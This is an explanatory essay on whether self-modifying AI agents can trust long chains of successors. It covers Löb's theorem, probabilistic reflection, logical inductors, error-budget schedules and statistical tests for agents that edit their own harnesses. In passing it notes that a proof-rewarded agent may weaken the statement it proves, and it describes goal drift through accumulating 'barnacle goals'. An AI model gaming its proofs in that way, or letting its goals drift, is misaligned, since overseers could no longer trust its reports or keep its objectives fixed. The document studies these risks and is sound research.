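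A third approach doesn't require the agents to prove anything before they act. In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of *updateless decision theory*. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence. Its earlier and later versions therefore judge by the same standard, which removes one reason for the earlier version to want to change the later one. These results concern trust only in the sense of not wanting to modify a successor.

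### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

A chain of valid proofs preserves whatever its specification describes, which may differ from what anyone wanted. In *The proof is in the spec*, Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus (2026) of Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, write that a machine-checked proof establishes only that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. The checker can't determine whether the definitions match the real program or whether the theorem expresses what was intended.

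Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which a language model had to translate into Lean a deliberately wrong argument that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45. The model's translation made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. In another study they cite, 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's basic checks, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. They also warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving.

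If the designers write the specification once and every generation keeps it, a mistake in it is another shared risk, because the chain preserves the wrong goal exactly. If successors restate the goal as their concepts develop, each restatement may introduce an error that proof checking doesn't catch, so every step again carries a risk of error.

Even a correct specification may permit too much. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a reservoir above a certain level, and it accepts any successor that it can prove will do so. It would accept one that also uses its spare computing time to calculate digits of π. The next successor might add another goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called such additions *barnacle goals*. They can accumulate until they take most of the agent's resources, even if every proof in the chain is valid.

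Barnacle goals arise because the agent looks for successors that are good enough. An agent that looked for the best successor would object to wasted computing time, at least if that time could serve the goal. But it would have to compare how well different successors are likely to do, and proofs about a single successor don't provide that comparison.

### What proofs cost now

A chain of a billion proofs was an odd proposal when even one proof about real software took years. Tolmach and Klaus note that verifying seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, took years of expert work on the specification before any proof mattered.

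The effort required for formal proof has since fallen steeply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that none of 239 test programs will crash or misuse memory on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts their length at about 180 million lines. One program of 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

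These figures weaken the objection that proving every rewrite would take more resources than any agent has. They have little relevance to Löb's theorem, because a compression library doesn't approve other programs. "This program never crashes" is also a far simpler property than "this program will accept only successors that serve the goal".

The proofs hold for a model of the machine. Anthropic and Theorem assumed a single-threaded program, a particular processor design and a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET lists risks that these assumptions leave out, including programs that do several things at once and hardware that does not work as specified. A computer chip is still the easiest place to apply logic, since engineers design chips to follow exact rules. An agent that acts in the wider world would need axioms about weather, markets and people, and nobody can write these down with anything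 like 99 per cent confidence. The 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff covers deterministic environments that the agent knows only in part, and they described their extension to probabilities as "very crude".

### The offer of 10^(−100)

Yudkowsky did not insist on proof for its own sake. In the discussion of his June 2013 post, a commenter asked why statistical methods wouldn't do, since some can show that the probability of failure is at most 10^(−100). Yudkowsky asked what method could show this for a general optimisation problem without trying 10^100 examples.

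He allowed that it is possible in some mathematical cases, where an object that lacks the desired property has an independent 50 per cent chance of revealing this in each trial. In those cases, about 333 trials that reveal no failure are enough. Tests for prime numbers work in a similar way. In other cases, he argued, even 10^100 samples are only as good as one's belief that they come from exactly the conditions the agent will meet, "down to the 100th decimal place".

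The commenter replied that the number of samples needed depends on the guarantee. Being that confident that two averages differ by at most 0.01 takes far fewer samples, and a few million are enough if the quantities lie between 0 and 1. This is correct, but an average can be accurate to within 0.01 even if one case in a thousand is a catastrophe. The commenter's other reply, which is harder to answer, is that neither statistics nor proof can solve a problem with no structure at all, and if there is enough structure to prove strong statements about self-modification, there may be enough for statistics to use.

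Yudkowsky said that if someone could use statistical techniques whose assumptions are true to get a conditionally independent failure probability of 10^(−100) per self-modification, he would "take it and not be picky about the source". He expected the difficulty to be making sure the assumptions were true. The only way he knew to get such a low probability was to start from transistors that rarely fail and prove that the whole program still works if any single instruction goes wrong.

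If a step suffers 10^(−8) faults on average, and the faults are independent, a program that survives any single fault fails with probability about 5 × 10^(−17). To get below 10^(−100), it would have to survive any eleven faults. One bad batch of chips would make the faults dependent and invalidate these figures. Another commenter pointed out that a theorem prover on the hardware of the time also failed far more often than once in 10^100 runs.

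Proof and statistics are therefore more alike than they first appear in the exchange. Each can give a tiny error per step if its assumptions are true, and each leaves a doubt about those assumptions that is much larger than 10^(−100). That doubt does little harm in a long chain if it is the same at every step. Proof has the advantage on this point when all the successors run on one well-understood kind of chip. A statistical guarantee has to assume that the test conditions match what each new successor will face, and a smarter successor may well put itself in situations that no earlier test included.

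## Self-trust by probability, and the error it leaves

An agent's assumptions about the world can be wrong because of false axioms, faulty chips or unrepresentative tests. An agent that uses probabilities to decide whether to trust its successor may also have to doubt its own reasoning. By Löb's theorem, no consistent proof system can prove in general that its own conclusions are true, so an agent that reasons with probabilities presumably has to hold back a little confidence too. If it has to hold back a fixed amount at every generation, the compounding argument applies even to a chain in which nothing goes wrong.

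### An agent that is 99 per cent sure of itself

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist, raised the problem in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*. He described a self-modifying program X that bases its decisions on a deduction engine, a component that proves mathematical statements. X could save energy by replacing the engine with a generator of pseudo-random answers. X should obviously refuse, presumably because the engine's answers are true, but Löb's theorem stops the engine from proving that they are.

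A commenter thought X would keep the engine even without this reason, because the engine can deduce that random answers would lead to random decisions, which almost never have the best results. Christiano replied with a choice between two boxes. If the engine reports that box B is fatal and box A contains a nickel, X opens box A. But before X has the report, the engine's usefulness depends on the general statement that if the engine finds A better than B, then A is better than B. By Löb's theorem, an engine that outputs this statement must also output that A is better, whatever the boxes contain.

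Christiano saw no way round this except to weaken the statement with a "probably". He therefore asked what Löb's theorem looks like for an agent that is only 99 per cent confident in itself. Take any statement A, any probability p and any time T, and compare two further statements:

- S1: at time T, X believes A with probability p.
- S2: at time T, X believes A with probability p, and A is true.

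X believes itself perfectly calibrated if it gives S2 exactly p times the probability that it gives S1. For example, if X thinks there is an even chance that it will believe A with probability 0.8 tomorrow, it should give a probability of 0.4 to both having that belief and A being true. Christiano expected Löb's theorem to rule out perfect calibration. He asked whether X's beliefs would contradict each other if the factor could lie anywhere between p − 0.01 and p + 0.01, and whether they would be strong enough to make X keep itself running.

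If 0.01 were the best tolerance an agent could achieve, it could not trust a long chain of successors. Suppose the last agent in a chain is certain that a plan is safe, and each earlier agent has to subtract 0.01 from the confidence of the one after it. The confidence falls to 0.5 after 50 generations and to zero after 100. A tolerance of 0.01 is also far too coarse for the small risks that matter in a long chain. One commenter noted that such an agent would always enter the lottery, because it would expect a 0.5 per cent chance of winning. A chain of a billion steps calls for an error rate of one in 100 billion, which is a billion times smaller than 0.01.

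### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that the tolerance can be much smaller. Yudkowsky announced the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*. Christiano had brought the idea to a week-long MIRI workshop, where the four spent the week proving that one version after another couldn't work. A version that looked as if it might work emerged a day after the workshop was due to end.

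The result concerns a logical language with a symbol P for the probabilities that the system itself assigns to sentences, including sentences that contain P. The *reflection principle* has two halves, which hold for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

- If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.
- If P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

Under the first half, whenever one of the system's probabilities lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does. Under the second, the system gives zero probability to the claim that the value lies in a range that doesn't actually contain it.

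The system still can't know its probabilities exactly. Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A system that knew its probabilities exactly would have no stable answer. At 30 per cent or above, it would know that the sentence is false and should have probability 0. Below 30 per cent, it would know that the sentence is true and should have probability 1. Under the reflection principle, 30 per cent is a stable answer. The system is certain that its probability is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, but it gives a 30 per cent chance to the value being slightly below 0.3 and a 70 per cent chance to it being slightly above. Christiano was content with this limitation, and remarked in the discussion that he never relies on exact comparisons of decimal numbers when he writes code either.

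This also answers his earlier question favourably, at least for an agent's beliefs about its present self. Suppose X assigns A probability p, and S1 is replaced with the statement that X's probability for A is within ε of p, where the tolerance ε can be any positive number. X is certain of this statement, so it gives probability p to the statement and A together, as calibration requires.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable assignment of probabilities exists, but it doesn't give a way to compute one. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain open until someone had a computable version and had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use it. The principle also covers only what a system knows about its own current probabilities, and a successor may have thought for longer and reached different ones.

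### Why Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong tested whether Löb's theorem still applies to an agent that is not certain but can make its margin of doubt as small as it likes. He rewrote the theorem's proof in terms of probabilities to see where it breaks.

Call the amount by which a statement's probability falls short of 1 the *doubt* about it, so that a probability of at least 0.95 means a doubt of at most 0.05. The proof needs three rules:

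1. If the system proves A, it proves that the doubt about A is smaller than any positive number one cares to name.
2. If the doubt about A is at most a, the system is almost certain that it is at most a + b, where b can be any positive number.
3. Doubts add. If the doubt about "A implies B" is at most a and the doubt about A is at most c, the doubt about B is at most a + c.

In ordinary logic, the second rule has no b. If a system proves A, it also proves that it proves A. The probabilistic version adds the error b because the system can determine its own probabilities only to within a margin.

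Now suppose the system proves that if the doubt about some statement Q is at most a, then Q is true. A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would conclude that the system proves Q. To derive this, construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if the doubt about L is at most t, then Q", where t is smaller than a. The argument then proceeds as follows:

1. Suppose the doubt about L is at most t − b.
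2. By rule 2, the system is almost certain that the doubt about L is at most t.
3. L links that condition to Q, so by rule 3 the doubt about Q is at most t − b plus some quantities that can be as small as one likes. The total is less than a.
4. The system has assumed that such a small doubt makes Q true. It has therefore proved that if the doubt about L is at most t − b, then Q.

In the ordinary proof, step 4 is L itself, so the system has proved L. This makes the doubt about L negligible, and Q follows. In the probabilistic version, step 4 is slightly weaker than L, because L requires the conclusion for any doubt up to t and the system has established it only up to t − b. b can be arbitrarily small, but the proof works only if it is exactly zero.

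The theorem could still be true even though its proof fails, so Armstrong gave a counterexample. Let Q be "1 + 1 = 3". The system disproves Q, so by rule 1 it proves that the opposite of Q has a probability above 99 per cent. If the system can also prove that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite sum to 1, it proves that Q's probability is below 1 per cent. It can therefore disprove "Q has a probability of at least 95 per cent". A false statement implies every statement, so the system proves that if Q has a probability of at least 95 per cent, then Q is true. If Löb's theorem for probabilities held, the system would then prove that 1 + 1 = 3, which it has already disproved.

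An ordinary proof system can disprove "1 + 1 = 3", but to conclude that it will never also prove "1 + 1 = 3", it would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem shows it can't do. A system that assigns probabilities can rule out giving a falsehood a high probability because the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1.

Armstrong also concluded that b can't be zero in a coherent system that knows its probabilities sum to 1. If b were zero, the broken proof would work again and the system would prove falsehoods.

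The failure of Löb's theorem removes an obstacle to self-trust, but doesn't establish self-trust for every sentence. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 95 per cent", and consider the statement "if G has a probability of at least 95 per cent, then G is true". This statement holds only if G is true, so a system that proved it would also prove G. The system would then give G a probability of nearly 1, which would make G false. Any workable form of self-trust must therefore allow a small margin of error for sentences like G.

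### A loss that an agent can spread as it likes

The extra error b could be a problem for a chain because each level of reasoning adds it again. When the first agent reasons about its successor's probabilities, it adds b once, and when it reasons about what the successor will conclude about the next agent, it adds b a second time. Suppose every agent uses the same system of probabilities, the first agent's doubt about some statement is at most a, and b is fixed at one in a million. After n levels, the first agent's bound on the doubt is a plus n millionths. After a million levels, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

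But b doesn't have to be fixed. Rule 2 holds for every positive number, so the agent can choose a new one at each level. If it uses b/2 at the first level, b/4 at the second, b/8 at the third and so on, the total after n levels is

b/2 + b/4 + b/8 + … + b/2^n = b(1 − 1/2^n),

which is less than b however large n is. The doubt stays below a + b for the whole chain. Rule 2 also has the system "almost certain" at each level, which leaves a second small doubt, but that can shrink on the same schedule.

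With a total allowance of 0.001, the tenth level uses about one in a million and the thirtieth about one in a trillion. Writing down the allowance for the billionth level takes about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The agent can avoid such long numbers by reducing the errors more slowly. Allowances of b/(1 × 2), b/(2 × 3), b/(3 × 4) and so on also total less than b, and the one for the billionth level takes only about 70 binary digits.

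Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small bound. He added that the agents would need a well-defined, computable P, and called that a far from trivial task.

An agent can choose the size of these errors because they are margins in its statements about probabilities, not chances that something will happen. A smaller margin takes more digits to write but doesn't make any successor safer, because the probability that a successor is faulty depends on how well its predecessor built and checked it.

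The reflective error hardly matters compared with the real risk of a flawed successor. If each successor has a one-in-100-billion chance of a fatal flaw, reflective errors that total 0.001 raise the bound on the loss over a billion steps from about 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. If the chance is one in a million, the chain is almost certain to fail with or without reflective errors. An agent that assumed a fixed reflective loss at every generation would add decay that its logic does not require.

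### The coin and the trust schema

These arguments concern probabilities for sentences, but an agent that builds a successor also cares about what the successor will do. It therefore has to compare expected utilities, which complicates trust even when neither agent makes a mistake. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrated this with a coin in their 2013 paper.

For expected utility, the counterpart of trust by proof would be a rule that an action is worth at least x on average if the successor calculates that it is. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and a correct guess about how it landed earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. The parent hasn't seen the coin, so it values a guess of heads at 0.5. The successor will lift the cup before it guesses. If it sees heads, it will correctly calculate that guessing heads is worth 1. The parent can't adopt this figure, as the rule requires, because by its own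 probabilities the same guess is worth 0.5.

Both calculations are right, because they are averages based on different evidence. The parent therefore needs a rule that connects its own expectations to the successor's without treating them as the same, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a *trust schema*, a pattern with one instance for each case, to do this. The simplest schema that works for the coin is conditional:

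the parent's expected utility, given that the successor calculates at least x, is at least x.

The parent knows that the successor will calculate a value of 1 for its chosen guess whichever way the coin landed. Under the schema, the parent expects to earn 1 if it builds the successor and 0.5 if it makes the guess itself. The parent doesn't need to know which guess the successor will make, so the schema satisfies the Vingean principle.

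In a chain, each parent might be able to guarantee only x minus some margin. If every agent also knows that its successors obey the schema within their own margins, the first agent's total loss is at most the sum of the margins. Margins that reflect only imprecise self-knowledge can shrink quickly enough to keep the sum small, as the b's did. But if a margin allows for a successor's miscalculations, its size depends on the successor.

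### Logical inductors

The reflection principle lacked an algorithm. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) supplied one for a related kind of reasoner. A *logical inductor* assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day. The probabilities are like market prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Roughly, a sequence of prices counts as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits from it. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable procedure can meet this condition for any theory whose theorems a computer can list.

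A logical inductor's current probability for a sentence provably approaches the probability it expects to hold later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why this property is too weak by itself to be a useful form of trust. Suppose a reasoner gives a sentence probability 0.5 and is sure that its future self will learn whether the sentence is true, then assign it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The reasoner's expected future probability is 0.5, which matches its present one, but it would be foolish to act on its future self's opinion.

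The self-trust theorem excludes this. Let φ_n be the sentence under consideration on day n, p_n a probability, and f(n) some later day. Then

E_n[ 1(φ_n) · Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n) ] ≳ p_n · E_n[ Ind(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n) ].

E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n, and P_f(n) is its probability on the later day f(n). 1(φ_n) is 1 if the sentence φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is a soft-edged indicator that is 0 when the later probability is at or below p_n, rises linearly to 1 over a narrow band above p_n, and stays at 1 beyond that band. The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall of the left side against the right shrinks to zero as n grows. Roughly, if the inductor supposes that its later probability for a sentence will be above 95 per cent, its present probability on that supposition is at least 95 per cent. This is close to Christiano's S1 and S2, but it compares an agent with its later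 self.

The soft edge is needed because of self-referring sentences. Suppose φ_n is the sentence "on day f(n), my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that its later probability will be exactly 0.5, it can work out that the sentence is false, even though its later self would give it 0.5. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns about 0.5. As with the reflection principle, trust holds up to an arbitrarily small imprecision.

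In the theorem, the later day f(n) can be any day that isn't too hard to compute, such as a billion days after day n or day 2^n. Day n can therefore trust a distant day directly, with one error instead of one for each daily step. If the inductor went one day at a time, its errors would add up, and the theorem doesn't rule out an infinite total, because errors that shrink to zero too slowly can still have an infinite sum.

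The theorem doesn't give the size of that one error on any particular day. The group writes that the properties of logical inductors hold "asymptotically (with poor convergence bounds) or in the limit". *Logical Induction* notes that if all of an inductor's probabilities on the 23rd day are replaced with zeros, it is still a logical inductor. The same is true for any finite number of days. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a given day or a chain of a given finite length.

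Turning the formula into a conditional probability also increases the error. The theorem bounds the difference between two products, so getting a probability "given that I will believe it" requires dividing by the probability of coming to believe it. If the shortfall is 0.001 and the inductor assigns only a 1 per cent chance to believing the sentence later, the conditional probability can be 0.1 too low. Trust is therefore least reliable in unlikely situations, where an agent might most want to rely on a successor.

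A logical inductor's later self runs the same algorithm with more computing time, whereas the successors of concern may have new code. An inductor doesn't choose actions, so the self-trust theorem covers trust in beliefs but not a successor's approval of further successors. The theorem still shows that a computable reasoner can trust its later beliefs without losing a fixed amount of confidence at every stage.

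### Distorted reflection

Philosophers had been working on the same conditional form of trust for decades. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a norm that he called Reflection. If Cr0 is a person's present *credence*, or degree of belief, and Cr1 is their credence at some later time, the norm requires that

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r.

In words, on the supposition that you will later believe A to degree r, you should believe it to degree r now.

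Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, discusses several cases in which this is bad advice. In one, due to David Christensen, you know that you are about to take a drug that makes people 99 per cent certain that they can fly by flapping their arms. Your later confidence is no evidence that you can fly. Briggs therefore restricts Reflection to people who are certain that they will update correctly, on true evidence. Since hardly anyone is certain of that, Briggs also derives a version for everyone else:

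Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D_r.

The *distortion* D_r is the amount by which you expect your later credence of r to exceed the credence your evidence at that time would support, as you judge it now. If you expect your later self to be underconfident, D_r is negative. The formula follows from the laws of probability alone, so it puts no limit on how large the distortion can be. But it makes precise the idea that someone who is nearly sure of updating correctly should nearly obey Reflection.

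In Briggs's worked example, which adapts a case of Patrick Maher's, you are 90 per cent sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that you will believe him completely whether he knows or is guessing. If he reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows, a 5 per cent chance that he guessed correctly and a 5 per cent chance that he guessed wrongly. Your present credence in heads, given that you will later be certain of it, should therefore be 0.95, which is a distortion of 0.05. Briggs then supposes that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, so that you could tell the difference if you weren't so easily persuaded. The distortion is still 0.05, even though his fast reports are worthless and his slower ones, nine in ten, are always right.

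The distortion can also be close to zero because expected overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. Briggs regards this as a lucky coincidence, not a result of confidence in one's future judgement. An agent choosing a successor has a particular reason not to count on this cancellation, because if it picks the most promising of several candidates, it is more likely to pick one whose merits it has overestimated.

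Briggs's formula applies to any two times, so the first agent in a chain can use it directly for the hundredth if it works out the distortion between them. That distortion may or may not grow with the length of the chain. If a hundred generations all learn about the coin from the same Persi, the first agent's credence in heads, given that the last agent is certain of it, is 0.95, the same as for one generation. If instead each generation has its own magician, who passes on the previous one's report with probability 0.9 and otherwise guesses, the right credence after n magicians is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^n. This is 0.95 after one, about 0.67 after ten and barely above 0.5 after fifty. The agent can't prevent this by choosing smaller margins, as it could with b, because the loss comes from the magicians' guesses.

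## Errors that shrink with each generation

The compounding argument keeps the risk of a faulty successor fixed, but agents that check their successors better and better could lower it at each step. Write ε_k for the conditional failure rate at step *k*. The survival probability is then a product of unequal factors:

survival probability after *n* steps = (1 − ε_1) × (1 − ε_2) × … × (1 − ε_n)

A long chain is fairly safe if this product levels off near 1, and doomed if it keeps falling towards zero.

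### The summability test

In an endless chain where every ε_k is below 1, the survival probability stays above zero exactly when the sum ε_1 + ε_2 + ε_3 + … is finite. Mathematicians call such errors *summable*.

1. The total probability of failure never exceeds the sum. Every chain that fails has a first failure. The probability that this comes at step *k* is the probability of getting through the earlier steps, which is at most 1, times ε_k. Adding up all the possible places for a first failure gives at most ε_1 + ε_2 + ε_3 + …
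2. If the sum is finite, some chance of survival remains. The later terms of a finite sum add very little, so there is a step *m* after which all the remaining errors together come to less than one half. A chain that reaches step *m* therefore has a better than even chance of never failing. Its chance of reaching step *m* is a product of finitely many numbers above zero, so it is above zero too.
3. If the sum is infinite, the survival probability falls to zero. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the survival probability after *n* steps is at most e^(−(ε_1 + … + ε_n)), which goes to zero as the sum grows.

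The first part does not require independence, and it holds for both overall and conditional failure probabilities. The third part requires conditional probabilities, because failures might all fall on the same few chains even if their overall probabilities have an infinite sum.

If the error probabilities add up to δ, the survival probability lies between 1 − δ and e^(−δ). For δ = 0.01, that is between 99 and 99.005 per cent. When δ is small, the way a designer divides it among the steps barely changes the chance of survival but greatly affects the resources needed.

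In the 2013 discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a commenter pointed out to Yudkowsky that the failure probabilities of successive generations could be 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, which add up to less than 2 per cent. The exact sum is 0.0111…, and the chain has a 98.9 per cent chance of surviving forever. The commenter wrote that the errors don't have to be tiny from the start, as long as they shrink fast enough.

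The same year, in a discussion of probabilistic self-trust, another commenter claimed that this was impossible. They accepted that infinitely many positive numbers can have a small sum, but thought that infinitely many factors between 0 and 1 must multiply to zero. One reply built a counterexample from the sequence 2, 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, which decreases towards 1. Dividing each term by the one before gives the factors 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, or 1 − 1/k² for *k* = 2, 3, 4 and so on. In their product, everything cancels except the first and last terms of the sequence, so the product approaches 1/2. A chain that runs a risk of 1/k² at step *k*, starting from the second, therefore has an even chance of surviving forever.

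The product of the factors after a given point approaches 1 as that point moves further out, which is all that convergence requires. The commenter had correctly noticed that this product is always less than 1, but that doesn't prevent convergence. The commenter accepted the correction.

### What a schedule costs

The table compares four ways of setting the error for a chain of a billion steps. The third limits the total error to 1 per cent over an endless chain, so its first error is 0.01 × 6/π², or about 0.0061.

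| Error at step *k* | At the first step | At the billionth step | Sum over a billion steps | Survival after a billion steps | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 1% | 10 million | 10^(−4,365,000) | 0 |
| 0.01/k | 1% | 10^(−11) | 0.213 | 81% | 0 |
| 0.0061/k² | 0.61% | 6 × 10^(−21) | 0.01 | 99% | 99% |
| 10^(−11) | 10^(−11) | 10^(−11) | 0.01 | 99% | 0 |

In the second schedule, the errors shrink to zero but still fail the summability test, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The sum grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of terms, so each time the chain becomes ten times longer, its survival probability falls by about 2.3 per cent of its value. That probability reaches one half after roughly 7 × 10^29 steps, which would take about 22 billion years at a trillion changes a second, so the certainty of eventual failure is a weak objection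 to such a chain.

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below ε takes about 3/ε trials without a failure, and a successor with a failure rate above ε would still have up to a one in 20 chance of passing. Under the 1/k² schedule, the first step needs about 490 trials and the thousandth about 490 million. The billionth needs about 5 × 10^20, which would take a machine running a billion trials a second nearly 16,000 years.

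An agent that knows how many changes it wants to make has a simpler option that needs fewer trials. It can make only *N* changes and allow each an error of δ/N, as in the last row of the table. For a billion changes and a total allowed error of 1 per cent, each change needs 300 billion trials and the whole chain needs 3 × 10^20, which is fewer than the 1/k² schedule needs for its billionth step alone. For a fixed total error, an equal split needs the fewest trials, because allowing slightly more error saves the most trials at the step with the smallest allowance.

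The total is still 3N²/δ trials, so doubling the number of changes quadruples the total. At δ = 0.01, a thousand changes would need 300 million trials, which is feasible for many kinds of software. The shrinking schedule is useful mainly for an agent that doesn't want to commit to a number of changes in advance.

### Why the errors would fall

Another commenter asked how the probabilities in the 2013 example would drop off if they were independent. The commenter thought it could happen if people or lesser AIs solved many problems for the agent between its changes, but found neither that much help nor that much time plausible. The reply was an analogy with the Chinese economy, which had been stagnant for a long time and had since come much closer to growing every year with high probability.

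Independence is irrelevant here, because independent risks can have different sizes, such as the risk of rolling a one on a six-sided die and then on a thousand-sided die. Answering the objection requires identifying a cause, and the analogy with China doesn't provide one.

Errors would most plausibly shrink because the agent becomes more capable. If each change lets the agent run more trials or search for flaws more cleverly, it can check the next change better. Suppose the first generation can run 30,000 trials, which gives an error of one in 10,000, and each later generation can run 1 per cent more than the last. The errors then shrink by about 1 per cent per step, and their sum over infinitely many generations is about 1 per cent.

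That growth can't last, because after about 18,500 steps the agent would need 10^80 times its original capacity, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. If growth stops after a thousand steps, the error per step stays at about five in a billion, and the chain has a half-life of about 145 million further steps. An agent in this position should make fewer changes once its checking stops improving.

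An agent could also keep changing, but more and more slowly. With a fixed capacity of a billion trials a day, an agent on the 1/k² schedule could make about 1,300 changes in its first year but only about 13,000 in a thousand years. It would keep improving, and its total risk would never exceed 1 per cent.

Better methods could do more than extra trials. If 21 checks each miss one bad successor in ten, and their misses are independent, only one bad successor in 10^21 passes them all, which is enough for the billionth step of the 1/k² schedule. Each further tenfold reduction takes one more check, so an agent could keep up with the schedule for a very long time. But one agent designed all the checks, so they may well share its blind spots and miss the same bad successors.

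Errors could also rise. Each agent is better at checking than the last, but its successor is also more capable and so harder to check. Whether ε_k falls depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured this over a long chain.

An agent that can reduce its errors must also choose to do so. A commenter on Yudkowsky's January argument suggested that a growing AI might use its extra computing power to make its changes more and more secure, but added that something would have to lead the AI to adopt this strategy. An AI might instead be designed to accept a risk of 10^(−10) per change and use the computing power for other things. Over a billion changes, it would have about a 10 per cent chance of losing the goal, and over 100 billion the loss would be nearly certain. The first agent therefore has reason to check that a successor will keep lowering the risk per change before approving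 it.

### Testing each change against the old version

Present-day agents already modify themselves, usually by editing their *harness* (the prompts, tools, memory and code around the language model) while the model stays fixed. Most such agents test a change on a small set of problems and keep it if the score goes up.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, compares agents that follow the score to a researcher who tests hundreds of hypotheses on one small dataset and publishes whatever looks significant. In one experiment, small language models rewrote their own prompts for school mathematics, and the proposals included one large improvement planted by ZayxShawn. Agents that followed the score kept about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 per cent of these did not help on fresh problems. When there was no real improvement to find, they still kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost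 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

PACE replaces the habit with a betting game. The old and new versions attempt the same problems, and the test counts only those that exactly one of them solves. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the new version at each of these problems. The stake grows by half if the new version solved the problem and shrinks by half if the old one did. The agent adopts the new version when the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer mixed run. If the new version is no better, the game is at best fair, so the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. With this rule, ZayxShawn's agents adopted the planted improvement and essentially nothing else.

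The 5 per cent limit applies to each proposal separately, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. If an agent considers a hundred useless changes, the test may let through five on average. The error limits add up without bound as the number of proposals grows, so the test gives no guarantee for a long run.

Wu and colleagues extend the idea to the whole run by giving each test a share of one error budget δ. If the number of tests is unknown, test *k* can get δ/[k(k + 1)]. This equals δ/k − δ/(k + 1), so neighbouring terms cancel and the shares add up to δ. They also suggest 6δ/(π²k²), the third schedule in the table above, and δ/K when the agent will run at most *K* tests. Failed tests use up their shares too, and restarting the program must not reset the count. If each test's conditional error rate is at most its share, the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ, whether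 or not the attempts are independent.

In this setting, the number of comparisons needed grows slowly as the allowed error shrinks. In the betting game, the agent would wait until its stake reached 1/α, where α is the current test's share of the error budget. With a total budget of 5 per cent, the billionth test needs a stake of 2 × 10^19, which the agent would reach after 110 straight wins. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many comparisons are enough for another simple test. If a change really improves the average score by 10 percentage points, and the agent wants a 90 per cent chance of noticing, the formula gives about 2,400 comparisons for the first test and 13,400 for the billionth.

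The number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, whereas the number of trials, 3/ε, grows in proportion to 1/ε. The betting test measures an average, which can rise even if a rare disaster becomes possible. The trials check for the disaster itself, and almost all of them pass without showing any sign of it. A reasonable amount of statistical testing can therefore keep a billion-step chain from losing ability, but protecting the chain against a rare loss of the goal would take far more.

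### How strict a budget can be

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also obtains a guarantee for a whole run by adding up errors. Under its rule, a change must bring enough gain on the tasks the agent currently fails and cause little disturbance on the tasks it currently gets right. For example, if the agent fails 30 per cent of its tasks, and its results on the others may shift by 5 points on average, the rule counts the whole shift as a possible loss, so the gain on the failed tasks must contribute more than 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points to the overall score, plus an allowance for measurement error. The paper proves that if the error probabilities of the steps sum to at most some β, then with probability at least 1 − β the final agent beats the first by at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each adoption. Again, the proof doesn't need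 the steps to be independent.

Their theory also explains why late improvements are harder to validate. As the average score approaches its maximum, the remaining gap *u* limits how much any change can gain, and telling a small gain from a small loss takes more runs. In the worst case, the expected number of runs grows at least in proportion to 1/*u*, whatever validation procedure the agent uses.

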